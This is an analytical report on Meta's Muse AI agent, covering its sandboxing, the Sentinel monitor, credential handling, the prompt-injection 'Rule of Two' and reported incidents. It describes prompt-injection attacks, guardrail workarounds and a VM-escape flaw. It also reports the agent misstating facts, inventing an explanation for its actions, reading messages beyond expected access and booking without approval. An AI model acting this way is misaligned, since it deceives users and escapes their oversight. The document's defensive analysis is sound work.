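Muse's closest rivals are OpenAI's Dots, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and the open-source OpenClaw. It is unclear how many people use any of them, so Muse's rank among consumer agents is unknown. OpenClaw's users would be especially hard to count, because anyone can run their own copy of the code.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Muse is doing well. Sensor Tower found that it reached 10 million American downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps of any kind had done. Clifton called Muse the first agent from a Big Tech company to launch in Britain. "Big Tech" normally covers companies like Google, Apple and Amazon but not OpenAI, so OpenAI's Dots may already have been available there.

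### Meta's reach and its reputation

Meta can offer Muse to an enormous audience. According to Veiga, an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in the third quarter, and the 11 million Muse users equal about 0.3% of that number. Meta has also turned this audience into users of a new product before. Meta (2026) reported that Threads, which people can join with an Instagram account, had passed 500 million monthly users by the second-quarter call.

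Meta also has a head start with businesses. PYMNTS reported that more than a million of them already had agents on WhatsApp and Messenger to answer customers and complete sales. Zuckerberg's favourite example was Movida, a Brazilian rental company whose WhatsApp agent handles a booking from start to finish. If Muse can deal with such agents directly, it could work with these businesses before a rival has signed them up one by one.

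But people already on Instagram needed little extra trust in Meta to join Threads, and connecting an inbox and a payment card to Muse takes much more. The Next Web pointed out that Meta, which is making promises about Muse's data, earns most of its money from knowing what people want. In August, Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Meta seems to know that trust is a problem, as Axios notes that Muse has more privacy options than Meta's earlier AI products.

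So far, distrust has not stopped millions of Americans and Canadians from signing up for Muse, or a good number of them from shopping through it. It may still limit how much access they allow. Many might let Muse look for a cheap flight but never let it read their email. Usage figures don't show how many others stayed away, because they count only people who joined. Finding out would require a survey of people who saw the ads and decided against signing up.

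## How does Muse limit what the agent can do?

Meta designed Muse assuming that someone may already have taken control of the agent, so the main limits lie outside the language model. The agent works in a closed-off part of its machine and never receives the user's real passwords, and a separate program called Sentinel checks everything it tries to send out. Emails and purchases also need the user's approval. These measures should limit the damage from an attack or a mistake, but the user can still approve something harmful that Muse proposes.

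The fullest public account of the design is Meta's own *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), published on the day of the American launch. Tarek Sheasha is a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which developed Muse. Staff there had been using the agent since early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes and calendars, let it run commands and left it to work unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned". Koh describes the same read-only option for users in Singapore, so Muse very probably has the same design there, although Meta may have changed some details since September.

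### The barriers inside Muse Secure VM

The first barrier separates the virtual machines, so an attacker who takes over one person's agent should not be able to reach anyone else's files.

As a second barrier, Meta divides each user's machine into two parts. One part contains the agent's program, the user's working files and the tools the agent runs. The other contains the services that store logins and check the agent's behaviour. The agent's part handles web pages and emails written by strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. If an injection succeeds, the attacker gains control of the agent's program, but that program holds no passwords and can't switch off the checks.

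The operating system enforces this inner barrier. The agent can act as an administrator in its own part of the machine, where it may need to install a tool, but Sheasha explains that it has only an ordinary user's rights outside. It has a separate file system and lacks the rights to inspect other running programs or change the machine's network settings.

The inner barrier is probably the weaker one, because the two sides of a Muse machine share a kernel (the core of an operating system), while separate virtual machines each have their own. Meta blocks some requests from the agent's side to the kernel, so fewer kernel flaws could weaken the barrier. The promise that other people's agents can't reach a user's data relies on a method that cloud companies have used for years, but the promise that Muse can't reach its own user's stored passwords depends more on how carefully Meta built this system.

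Neither barrier controls how the agent uses the tools it already has. An agent with permission to send emails can send a bad one without breaching either barrier, so Meta added Sentinel.

### One email, from draft to sending

Suppose a user in Singapore has connected Gmail to Muse and allowed it to send emails from the account. The user asks Muse to email a restaurant about a reunion dinner for eight and to mention a guest's shellfish allergy.

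The agent's program sends the request and any relevant notes to the language model, which runs outside the user's machine. A safety service checks what goes to the model and what comes back. It looks for prompt injection and other threats using its own models and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Meta runs this service on the protected side of the inner barrier, where the agent can't alter it.

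The model then produces a draft and a proposed action, which is to send that text to the restaurant's address. The agent can't carry out the action by itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel compares whatever is leaving the machine with the policies already in place, and sends the user a notification if it finds none that authorises the action. There are three possible results:

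- **Allowed:** an existing permission covers the action, so it goes ahead.
- **Blocked:** the action breaks a limit, for example because Muse has read-only access to Gmail.
- **Put to the user:** Sentinel sends an approval request and holds the action until the user answers.

Muse should ask the user to approve the restaurant email. Meta promises that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email, so permission to send through Gmail doesn't replace approval of the message itself. It is less clear whether a user can waive this approval, for instance by approving all emails to one restaurant for a day. Axios reports that permissions can cover a whole task or a period of time, which suggests that Muse may allow something similar in some cases.

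Sentinel sends the approval request to the user without going through the language model. If the model handled the request, an attacker who controlled the model could describe an email to a stranger as a reply to the restaurant, or falsely report that the user had approved it.

The user still has to check the model's message, because it may have the right address but the wrong date, or include a private detail from another email. Sentinel can make sure the user has a chance to stop the message, but it can't verify that the date is the one the family meant.

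If the user approves, the message goes out through Gmail and Muse adds it to the activity record.

Sentinel's reliability depends partly on how it makes decisions. A fixed rule, such as "no sending from this account", applies however cleverly an attacker words an email, but a judgement, such as whether a web request looks suspicious, can be wrong. Meta calls Sentinel a separate agent, which suggests that it uses both fixed rules and judgement.

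### How Muse uses a password it cannot see

Some services have no connector, so Muse has to log in through its browser. Meta says that any login a user shares goes into secure storage, and that Muse can use it without seeing it. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news site, reports that the system uses encrypted vaults and surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real password.

In a typical system of this kind, the real password stays in the vault and the agent handles only the stand-in. When the agent logs in, a program on the protected side supplies the password to the website. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal everything it holds would get only the stand-in, which should be useless anywhere else. Meta says the protection also covers passwords that people type into Muse's browser themselves. This is harder to guarantee, because Muse reads and fills in pages in the same browser.

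Connectors usually avoid the problem. To connect Gmail to another program, the user normally signs in with Google, and Google gives the program a separate key with limited rights. The user can cancel that key later without changing their password.

Hiding a password prevents an attacker from stealing it, but it doesn't prevent Muse from misusing the account. Once Muse has logged in to a shop, it can put the wrong things in the basket even if it doesn't know the password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, points out that a valid login doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorized to take. One-time card numbers protect payments in a similar way and have the same limitation.

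The vault also requires trust in Meta. Gear Live (2026), a technology site, notes that in 2019 Meta was found to have stored user passwords in readable form on its internal systems. A similar failure with Muse could expose logins to other companies' services. Users can reduce that risk by choosing a connector where one exists and never storing a password they also use elsewhere. Meta has also promised support for 1Password, a password manager, so Muse can use logins people already keep there.

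### Permissions and the activity record

A login alone does little to define what an agent may do, so the user's permissions matter a great deal. Axios lists several ways to narrow them. The examples in this table are invented, and Muse may not offer every option for every service.

| Limit | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Muse can read Gmail but not send from it | It can find last year's booking but can't reply to the restaurant |
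| One service | Muse can use Agoda but not Gmail | It can look for a hotel without seeing the inbox |
| One task | Muse can use the calendar to plan a trip to Bangkok | It can't use the calendar for other jobs |
| One transaction | Muse can buy one pair of shoes | A second pair needs a new approval |
| A set period | Muse can read email until Sunday | Access ends even if the user forgets about it |

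Time limits are particularly useful for an agent that works in the background. People tend to remember a purchase they approved, but they can easily forget that Muse has been reading their inbox since October. Similarly, GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) notes that a request to keep looking for a gift can stay active in Muse Spaces, an area for recurring tasks, long after the chat in which it began.

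Muse's firmest limit is on purchases. According to GeekRadar, each one needs a separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. GeekRadar relies on Meta's British pages, but Meta made the same general promise about purchases at the American launch, and there is no obvious reason for Singapore to be different.

The access users give Muse varies among its British partners. At some, people connect an account so that Muse can retrieve an existing booking or reorder something, while at others Muse uses the shop's website. Shopee and Klook may differ too, so it makes sense to read the permission screen for each.

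Read-only access limits what Muse can change in an account, but not what it can read. A user who connects Gmail to find one restaurant booking may also let Muse read medical letters and bank notices. An inbox also contains text from strangers, so even read-only access can expose the agent to prompt injection.

Muse also keeps what Meta describes as "a complete audit trail" of everything it has done and plans to do. The plans are arguably more useful, because the user can cancel a task before it has any effect. The list of past actions can't unsend an email, but it may help the user notice a problem early or explain it to a shop.

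Gear Live objects that Meta writes the audit trail, and that Sentinel is a Meta program checking another Meta program on a Meta server. This is a good reason not to treat the audit trail as independent evidence, but users can check it against records that other companies produce, such as the Sent folder in Gmail or a card statement. The objection is weaker when the threat is a stranger's malicious web page, since Meta has every reason to want Sentinel to stop that. It is more serious when the concern is what Meta itself can see.

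### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

Meta does not claim to have solved prompt injection, which its 2025 guide for developers, *Agents Rule of Two*, calls "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the first Muse Spark model, like many rival models, was susceptible to prompt injection when working as an agent. Muse launched with a later version. Sheasha says Meta trained its model to be aware of prompt injection, but expects attacks to sometimes reach the agent through the data it reads.

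Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. If someone types "delete all bookings" into the name field of a restaurant's form, a well-built website stores those words as a name. A language model has no such strict separation. Developers can mark which parts of its input come from the user and train the model to prioritize those parts, which makes it more likely to respond correctly but doesn't guarantee it.

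An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads. If a restaurant's email says "please reply with the number of guests", a helpful agent should do that. But an attacker's email may ask for a reply too, so the model has to infer from context whether replying serves the user's purpose. An attacker can also keep changing the wording until something works, so the defence has to handle every version.

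At Muse's size, even a very good defence would let many attacks through. If each of its 11 million North American users received one malicious message a month and the model resisted 99.9% of them, about 11,000 a month would still get past it. If the safety service then caught 95% of those, about 550 would remain. These rates are invented, and the last figure assumes that the two defences fail independently. Wording that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past a classifier as well.

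Better models should make failures less common. Pogorelec reports that Meta trained the newer Wonder models not to share private information without permission, and that Meta called Wonder its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best follows its intended behaviour. Meta promised a report with further safety evaluations. Some failures will remain, so it is still important to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

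### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published a rule for this problem on 31 October 2025, just over ten months before it launched Muse. The rule applies until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It allows an agent to have no more than two of these three properties in a single session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
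- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

A new session begins when the model starts again with none of the earlier text in its input. The rule builds partly on what software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Willison (2025) warns that any system with all three has "a nasty security hole". Meta's third property is broader than his because it also covers actions such as placing an order.

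Meta illustrates the danger with an imaginary agent called Email-Bot, which breaks the rule because it reads incoming email, has access to the whole inbox and can send messages. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker, and Email-Bot does so. Removing any one of these properties would stop the attack. For example, Email-Bot could read messages only from trusted senders, or a person could check each draft before it goes out.

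A hypothetical travel assistant satisfies the rule. It searches the web (property A) and has the user's private information (property B), so Meta restricts property C in two ways. The assistant must ask a person to confirm any action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. It can open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself.

Muse has all three properties in ordinary use. To plan the weekend in Bangkok, it reads restaurants' websites, looks at the user's calendar and books a hotel. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three should not act autonomously and must be supervised, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

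Muse can meet that condition for emails and purchases, provided that users read what they approve. But while the travel assistant asks before every action, Muse can carry out some lower-risk actions under an earlier permission, possibly while nobody is watching. In those cases, Muse meets the condition only if Sentinel counts as a reliable means of validation.

Meta was cautious about that idea in 2025. It said it still preferred human approval and traditional software controls, and would keep researching whether oversight agents could do the job. It also predicted that background processes would be difficult to fit into the rule, because stopping to ask a person is disruptive. One of Muse's main attractions is that it can keep working after the user closes the app. By Meta's own standard, the case for allowing this depends heavily on how reliable Sentinel is, and there is little public evidence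 about that.

Another way to meet the rule is to separate the risky parts of a job. Meta gives the example of an agent that searches the internet without private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Muse can run several sub-agents, so one could in principle read unfamiliar websites while another handled the inbox. Muse's long-running conversation and memory make this separation harder, because both are meant to carry information between tasks.

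Users can also reduce the risk by choosing which jobs to give the agent. Radochia's daily eBay searches need almost no private data, so an attacker who planted a malicious listing could steal little from an agent that did nothing else. The agent would be a more valuable target if it also had access to his Gmail account.

The rule deals only with the most serious results of prompt injection. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes, so an agent could satisfy it and still fail to cancel a Chope booking.

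### How often should Muse ask?

Approval requests work only if people read them. A restaurant booking might take thirty turns of the agent's loop, so asking for approval at every turn would mean thirty requests for one booking. Most people would soon start tapping "allow" without looking. Someone who reads one request in ten will, on average, miss nine out of ten harmful ones. The published description of the rule also gives a user blindly confirming a warning as an example of how a compliant design can still fail.

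If Muse checks with the user too rarely, it might make a series of small decisions that the user never sees, and a mistake could go unnoticed until the family arrives at the wrong restaurant.

Meta has Muse request approval for sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorised them. Executives told Axios they knew frequent requests could lead people to approve by reflex. Narrow permissions are meant to reduce this risk by letting a user approve a limited kind of action once rather than every time.

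This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on which actions count as sensitive. Emails and purchases clearly do. Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention deleting files, though a deleted photograph may be impossible to recover. For its Wonder models, Meta advises having a person confirm anything irreversible. That would be a better test for Muse than whether an action involves money or email, as long as the system can identify in advance what will be hard to undo.

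The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. GeekRadar points out that an order can have the correct price and the wrong shoe size. A user who sees only the shop's name and the total can't catch that error. Checking the item, the seller and the delivery date before approving is worthwhile because the user can still change the order just by editing the basket.

### The bug bounty and outside tests

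Meta runs a bug bounty programme that pays people who find security flaws in Muse and report them responsibly. It ran the programme privately before the launch and opened it to everyone on 8 September. Sheasha says Meta pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

These sums are large enough to give skilled researchers a good reason to examine Muse. The second figure also shows that Meta thinks a successful prompt injection is possible and will pay a lot to learn of one. But both figures are maximums, and they don't show how many flaws researchers have found or how quickly Meta fixed them. A bounty also gives less assurance than a systematic audit, because researchers choose what to examine and may all concentrate on the same few parts.

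Outsiders have tested Muse's resistance to attack more than its other protections. Security researchers in the private programme found problems that Meta used to strengthen the system, and Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injections occasionally got past the guardrails in pre-launch tests. No independent audit of the inner barrier, Sentinel or the password vault appears to be public. The journalists who reviewed Muse mainly tested whether it was useful. Koh and Radochia gave it real tasks, but neither tried to attack it.

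Users can check some of the promises themselves. Someone who has given Muse read-only Gmail access can ask it to send a test message to their own address, which it should be unable to do. They can also ask it to prepare a cheap order and see whether an approval request arrives before it pays. These tests would show that the controls work in normal use, but not that they would hold during an attack. Users cannot check whether the agent can see a stored password or whether all its traffic passes through Sentinel, because that would take a security specialist with access to the inside of the machine.

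## What has gone wrong with Muse so far?

Muse has given a seller's home address to a stranger, read messages from an app its user never connected, and sent Meta employees bank balances that weren't theirs. Meta's engineers and an outside researcher have also found security flaws in the system. None of the public reports describes a theft or an injury.

Muse's failures are of three kinds: misread permissions, false statements and software flaws. When a permission is misread, Muse does something that a setting technically allows but the user didn't expect. The false statements come from the language model. The software flaws are in the programs around the model, and an attacker might exploit them.

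| Case | Became public | Kind of failure | Known harm | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace sale in Toronto | Late September | Misread permission and false statement | A stranger got the seller's address | No general fix announced |
| Columnist's messages on a Mac | Late September | Disputed access and false statement | Loss of privacy, if his account is right | Apple added controls in November |
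| Flaw found by an outside researcher | Late September | Software flaw | None reported | Meta added a warning |
| Flaws found before launch | 5 October | Software flaw | None reported | Meta made urgent repairs |
| Signal messages | 18 November | Misread permission | Loss of privacy | Not at the time of the report |
| Bank balances and other stray messages | 18 November | False statement or software flaw | Alarmed employees | Meta says it has dealt with many of them |

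### The Marketplace sale in Toronto

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day as an experiment. He wanted to sell a computer keyboard. Muse accepted a low offer, gave out his address and told the buyer to come at a time when Robb was away, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. The buyer arrived late at night. Muse then sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!", according to Sataua's (2026) Fortune article, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*.

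Robb learned of the visit only afterwards, when Muse told him about it. He and the buyer eventually made amends.

Robb posted screenshots of the exchange, so there is little doubt that Muse made the arrangement. The dispute is over whether he had allowed it. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that Meta's past investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that this reply did not explain Robb's own case. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, summarized Meta's position as being that Muse usually asks for permission.

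Robb later said that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the pickup, but that he had expected to give another approval before anyone visited, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). If so, he and Meta could both be right, because Robb had allowed Muse to answer buyers and Muse handled the price, the address and the time of the visit as part of those answers.

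An approval request should have stopped this. Sentinel can hold a message until the user agrees to it. But if Sentinel found a permission to send Marketplace messages, it may have let them all through, because a home address is sent as ordinary message text. Meta's firmest promises cover emails and purchases, not Marketplace replies. Meta also says that Muse asks before sensitive actions, which surely include inviting a stranger to someone's home.

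Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, told Fortune that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Robb's setting gave Muse more access than it needed to sell the keyboard. The best remedy would be to split the permission. Muse could answer questions about the keyboard and accept any price above a minimum, but it would need approval to disclose an address or agree to a meeting. That might mean one or two extra requests per sale, which most sellers would accept.

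Robb's solution was to tell Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. A seller in Singapore could tell Muse to agree to meet buyers only at an MRT station. Such instructions should help, but the language model has to follow them each time, so they are weaker than a rule that Sentinel enforces.

The false message that Robb was there is a separate problem, because permission to reply doesn't make a false reply acceptable. A language model can produce "Yep, I'm here!" as a natural answer to a buyer who has just arrived, without any evidence of where the seller is. Muse should have been required to check with Robb or tell the buyer that it couldn't confirm where he was.

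Meta does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

### Private messages on Macs and phones

At about the same time, Jason Aten, a columnist for the American business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read private messages on his Mac although he had not asked it to. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) made the stronger allegation that Muse uploaded past and present messages to Meta's cloud even when the user had told it not to.

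Muse's first explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications. Reece (2026) judged in *Muse privacy and trust* that Muse had clearly made this up.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without consent. Andy Stone, its vice-president of communications, said Muse can read the Messages app only if the user has turned on both Muse's Messages connector and Full Disk Access, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported. Full Disk Access is a Mac setting that lets a program read other apps' files.

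Reece, who develops the Mac app Micro.blog, tested part of this claim. His app, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox, which normally confines a program to its own files. He added code that tried to open the Messages database, and the Mac blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through Terminal, an app that might already have Full Disk Access. The Mac displayed a permission request, which he thought Aten would have noticed. He was "pretty confident" that Muse doesn't read the database without permission, though he acknowledged that nobody could easily reconstruct what happened on Aten's computer.

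The test is good evidence about the database, but a program can also read a message from the screen. In November, Reuters reported a similar case involving Signal, an encrypted messaging service, in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen posts by Meta employees about unwanted behaviour by Muse. One woman wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, although she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps".

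To find out how this could happen, Paul worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices:

- On an Android phone, Muse got the text through its permission to read notifications.
- On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities operate a computer.
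- On an iPhone, the same requests failed.

In both successful tests, Muse relied on broad permissions that the user had granted during setup, not on a Signal connector. Signal's encryption couldn't prevent this because it protects messages as they travel between devices. The receiving phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so a program with access to the screen or notifications can read the same text as the owner.

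The tests therefore confirm that Muse can read Signal messages without a connector. The employee said she had not asked it to, but the testers had, so the tests don't show how often Muse does this without being asked.

They also show a gap in Stone's answer about Aten. Even if Muse can't open the Messages database without Full Disk Access, it may still be able to read a conversation in an open window. That is one possible explanation for what Aten saw. But AppleInsider's claim about past messages fits reading the database better than reading the screen, unless Muse scrolled back through the conversation.

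Meta told Reuters that the cases were "isolated incidents" and that Muse can enter other apps only with permissions that people explicitly grant. In a statement reported in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026), a spokesperson said that Android users must opt in before any app can read notifications, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

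A Meta employee disagreed about Android. He had also received unexpected messages about apps he hadn't connected, and found that Muse had access to notifications by default. He may have granted access during setup and forgotten, or employees may have had a version with different defaults. Someone installing Muse might also think the request for notification access is about letting Muse send alerts, when it lets Muse read the alerts from every other app.

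If people did grant these permissions, it is still mainly up to Meta to fix the problem. Muse could stay out of each app until the user specifically allows access to it, even if the phone's settings allow more. Sentinel is unlikely to solve the problem in its present form, because it mainly checks what leaves the user's virtual machine, and the private messages are coming in.

Paul's tests indicated that the access was still possible in mid-November. Apple changed its operating system that week to give people more control over how agents use their data. Android users can turn off Muse's access to notifications in the phone's settings, but they then lose any reminders that depend on it. They can also set Signal to hide the sender and message text in its notifications.

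Muse's false explanation to Aten needs a different remedy. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer, even though its input may contain no record of the real cause. The program could instead look up the entry in Muse's activity record and show the user which permission Muse had used. That would also help Meta investigate complaints. TechCrunch, whose report InternetUA carried, suggested that Meta work with Aten to find out what had happened instead of only denying it.

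### Bank balances and other stray messages

Another employee in the Reuters investigation used Muse for weather and tide information when he went fishing. In early November, Muse also told him that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse, and feared that it was sending him someone else's details.

Colleagues also reported that Muse wrote to them about childcare they hadn't asked for, offered unwanted career advice and mentioned orders they had never placed. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case in which Muse offered to contact the seller of a coffee table, and the employee replied that this was "not my conversation". That message led to concern about a "possible cross-account context leak", meaning Muse might be mixing one person's information into another's chat.

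Meta says Muse invented many of these messages. A member of its Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push the agent to engage people between sessions, and that it seemed to hallucinate in response. He said the invented messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, and that some people had received updates on Bitcoin balances. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, said the company had already addressed the hallucinations.

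This explanation is plausible, because a model may write an update whenever the surrounding program prompts it for one, even if there is nothing to report. An exact figure like $2,722.58 doesn't show that the accounts are real, because a model can produce one as easily as a round number.

But Meta has not proved it publicly. Ma wrote that the stray messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", without saying who had confirmed it. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the balances or taken them from other people. Roberts claimed only that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations. Meta could probably settle the question by searching its records, which outsiders can't search, for a user with those two balances or for the original conversation about the coffee table.

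Invented balances are a nuisance that Meta could prevent by letting Muse send no update when it has no news and requiring each update to cite the email, price or calendar entry behind it. If the balances are real, the barriers between users have failed, and Meta would have to find out how the balances crossed from one account to another.

In the United States, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multistate investigation into reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Meta has 30 days to answer his formal demand for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026). The investigation does not establish that the exposure happened.

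One of the posts describes something that invented text alone could not explain. An employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If so, Muse broke its firmest rule, to seek separate approval for every purchase. The employee might instead have approved the booking by mistake, or given an instruction that Muse took as approval. A record of the approval request, if there was one, would show which happened. Meta has not publicly explained this case.

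Meta told Fortune that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one and have some functions not available elsewhere. That is a fair reason for caution about the Airbnb booking and the bank balances, but it explains the Signal case less well, because testers outside Meta got the same result.

Roberts's phrase "isolated incidents" is hard to assess, because nobody outside the company knows how many employees were using Muse or how many problems went unreported. Many of the posts came from a group that exists to collect complaints, so they would make any product look unreliable. But even if Muse went wrong in one of these ways only once in every million days of use, its roughly 2.5 million daily users in North America would still experience two or three cases a day.

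### Security flaws before and after the launch

Some Meta employees objected to Muse before its public release, saying that the agent had worked around its guardrails and exposed users' photos, according to a 9 September agency report published by TechCentral as *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026). Meta released it anyway. The people affected were probably employees, since they were testing Muse at that stage, but it is unclear who saw the photos.

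More serious problems came to light on 5 October. Koebler (2026) reported for 404 Media, in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, that Meta's engineers had found several security flaws in the weeks before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. A flaw of this type can also put other users' virtual machines at risk. The matter reached Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends on fixes.

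The evidence for this is fairly strong. Koebler had an anonymous source at Meta and also saw security documents and an internal post in which three executives described the work. According to the post, the work began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out 12 days after the work began, so some of it probably continued once the public was using Muse.

Koebler's source was much more pessimistic than the executives. The source complained of "half-baked protections" rushed out to avoid delaying the launch, and said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account of what colleagues think, and the predicted breach has not happened so far. Koebler notes that an intense security effort before a major release is not necessarily unusual. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

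These flaws affected the outer barrier, which surrounds each user's virtual machine. Cloud companies have long experience with such barriers, but new flaws still turn up, even in old and widely used code.

An outside researcher found another flaw and reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme. The flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine and the sensitive personal information on it, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), which cited The Information. For users, this was at least as worrying as a route into Meta's databases, because the virtual machine holds their files and stored logins.

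Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. The warning may make people more careful, but it is less clear whether Meta has also fixed the flaw in the software.

There is no public sign that anyone used these flaws to steal data. Meta found some of them before Muse had any outside users, and a researcher who reports a flaw for a reward has little reason to exploit it. But a careful thief would try to leave no trace, and Meta is the only company that can search its systems for one.

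Users cannot fix flaws like these by changing their settings. Meta has to repair them, and an independent audit of the repairs would be more reassuring than Meta's own assurances. Because every agent runs in Meta's cloud, a repair there can reach users in Singapore without an app update. In the meantime, people can limit what an attacker would find by connecting fewer accounts and deleting logins they no longer need.

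Other companies have had trouble with their agents too. Paul notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which agents unexpectedly hacked other companies and weakened systems designed to monitor the agents.

### Incidents in Singapore

No news outlet appears to have reported a Muse incident in Singapore since the launch on 28 October. Siew raised privacy and safety concerns on 29 October as reasons for people to hesitate, not in response to a local case. The closest thing to an incident was in Koh's test, when Muse failed to cancel a restaurant booking, an ordinary error with no reported harm.

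The lack of reports from Singapore is only weak evidence that Muse is safer there. Among more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada, only two ordinary users, Robb and Aten, made complaints that attracted wide attention. If 180,000 people in Singapore used Muse, which is only a guess, the same rate would produce about 0.03 such complaints. Singapore would therefore probably have none even if Muse were just as likely to go wrong there.

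Some failures would also be hard to notice. The employee with the Signal message only learned that Muse had read it because Muse reminded her to reply. Most of the other November cases became public because a reporter saw posts from inside Meta, and no comparable collection of complaints from Singapore is public.

Meta has not announced any difference in the Singapore version that would prevent the same problems. Android users there have reason to check whether Muse can read their notifications, and anyone who lets it answer buyers has reason to find out exactly what it may agree to. If Muse sends an unexplained message, it makes sense to save a screenshot and look at the activity record before asking Muse for the reason, because the model may invent one.

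## What personal data does Muse take in, and who can see it?

Muse can take in almost anything in the accounts and apps its user gives it access to, and it adds its own notes about the user and the people they know. The main copy stays on the user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud, but some data has to leave that machine for Muse to work. Meta's policy bars its staff from looking inside the machine, though it is technically possible. Meta has promised a version that would make this impossible, but does not appear to have released it.

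### What comes in

Connectors are probably Muse's largest source of personal data. According to SiliconANGLE, they can bring in financial and health data as well as email and calendars. Muse also receives what the user types or says, the pages it opens in its browser and, on some devices, notifications and screenshots.

Someone in Singapore might connect Gmail so that Muse can find a hotel booking. The same inbox may hold a receipt for a birthday present sent to a flat in Tampines. A language model could easily use the shipping address and a gift note that begins "Dear Mum" to work out where the user's family lives.

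Muse's privacy disclosures list 31 types of data, and it ranked second among AI apps in a comparison by the privacy software company Surfshark, according to *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The ranking is only a rough guide because it counts types of data rather than amounts, so one email counts the same as ten years of email. An agent that connects to other services will also naturally list more types than a chatbot.

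### What Muse writes down

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the agent's internal instructions and found that Muse keeps a set of pages about the user and the people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read. It updates these pages every hour. They can record how two people met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a group of friends. Muse also reviews the day's conversations every night.

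Some of the notes are guesses, because Muse has instructions to infer goals the user has never stated and to learn which kinds of prompt the user responds to. One example is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". A note like this can make a reminder to book a reunion dinner more useful by timing it for when the user will act on it, but it would also be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell that person something.

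Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. The findings come from Muse's instructions, so they don't show how detailed or accurate a typical user's pages are. For example, a model could easily mistake teasing between two sisters for a serious quarrel.

Users can see these notes in Muse's file browser or ask for a copy. James (2026), in *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, described how Muse sent 6.8 GB of files to his Google Drive, including memory files, logs of the agent's work and SSH key files, which programs use to log in to other computers. Meta says users are meant to have this access. Such access is unusually open, but someone who picked up the user's unlocked phone might be able to request the same archive.

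EPIC, an American privacy group, warns in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may mislead people. A human agent, such as a lawyer, often has a duty to act in the client's best interest, and EPIC considers it a mistake to assume that an AI agent does too. The warning is relevant to the nudges because Meta decides what Muse should encourage people to do.

### What leaves the machine

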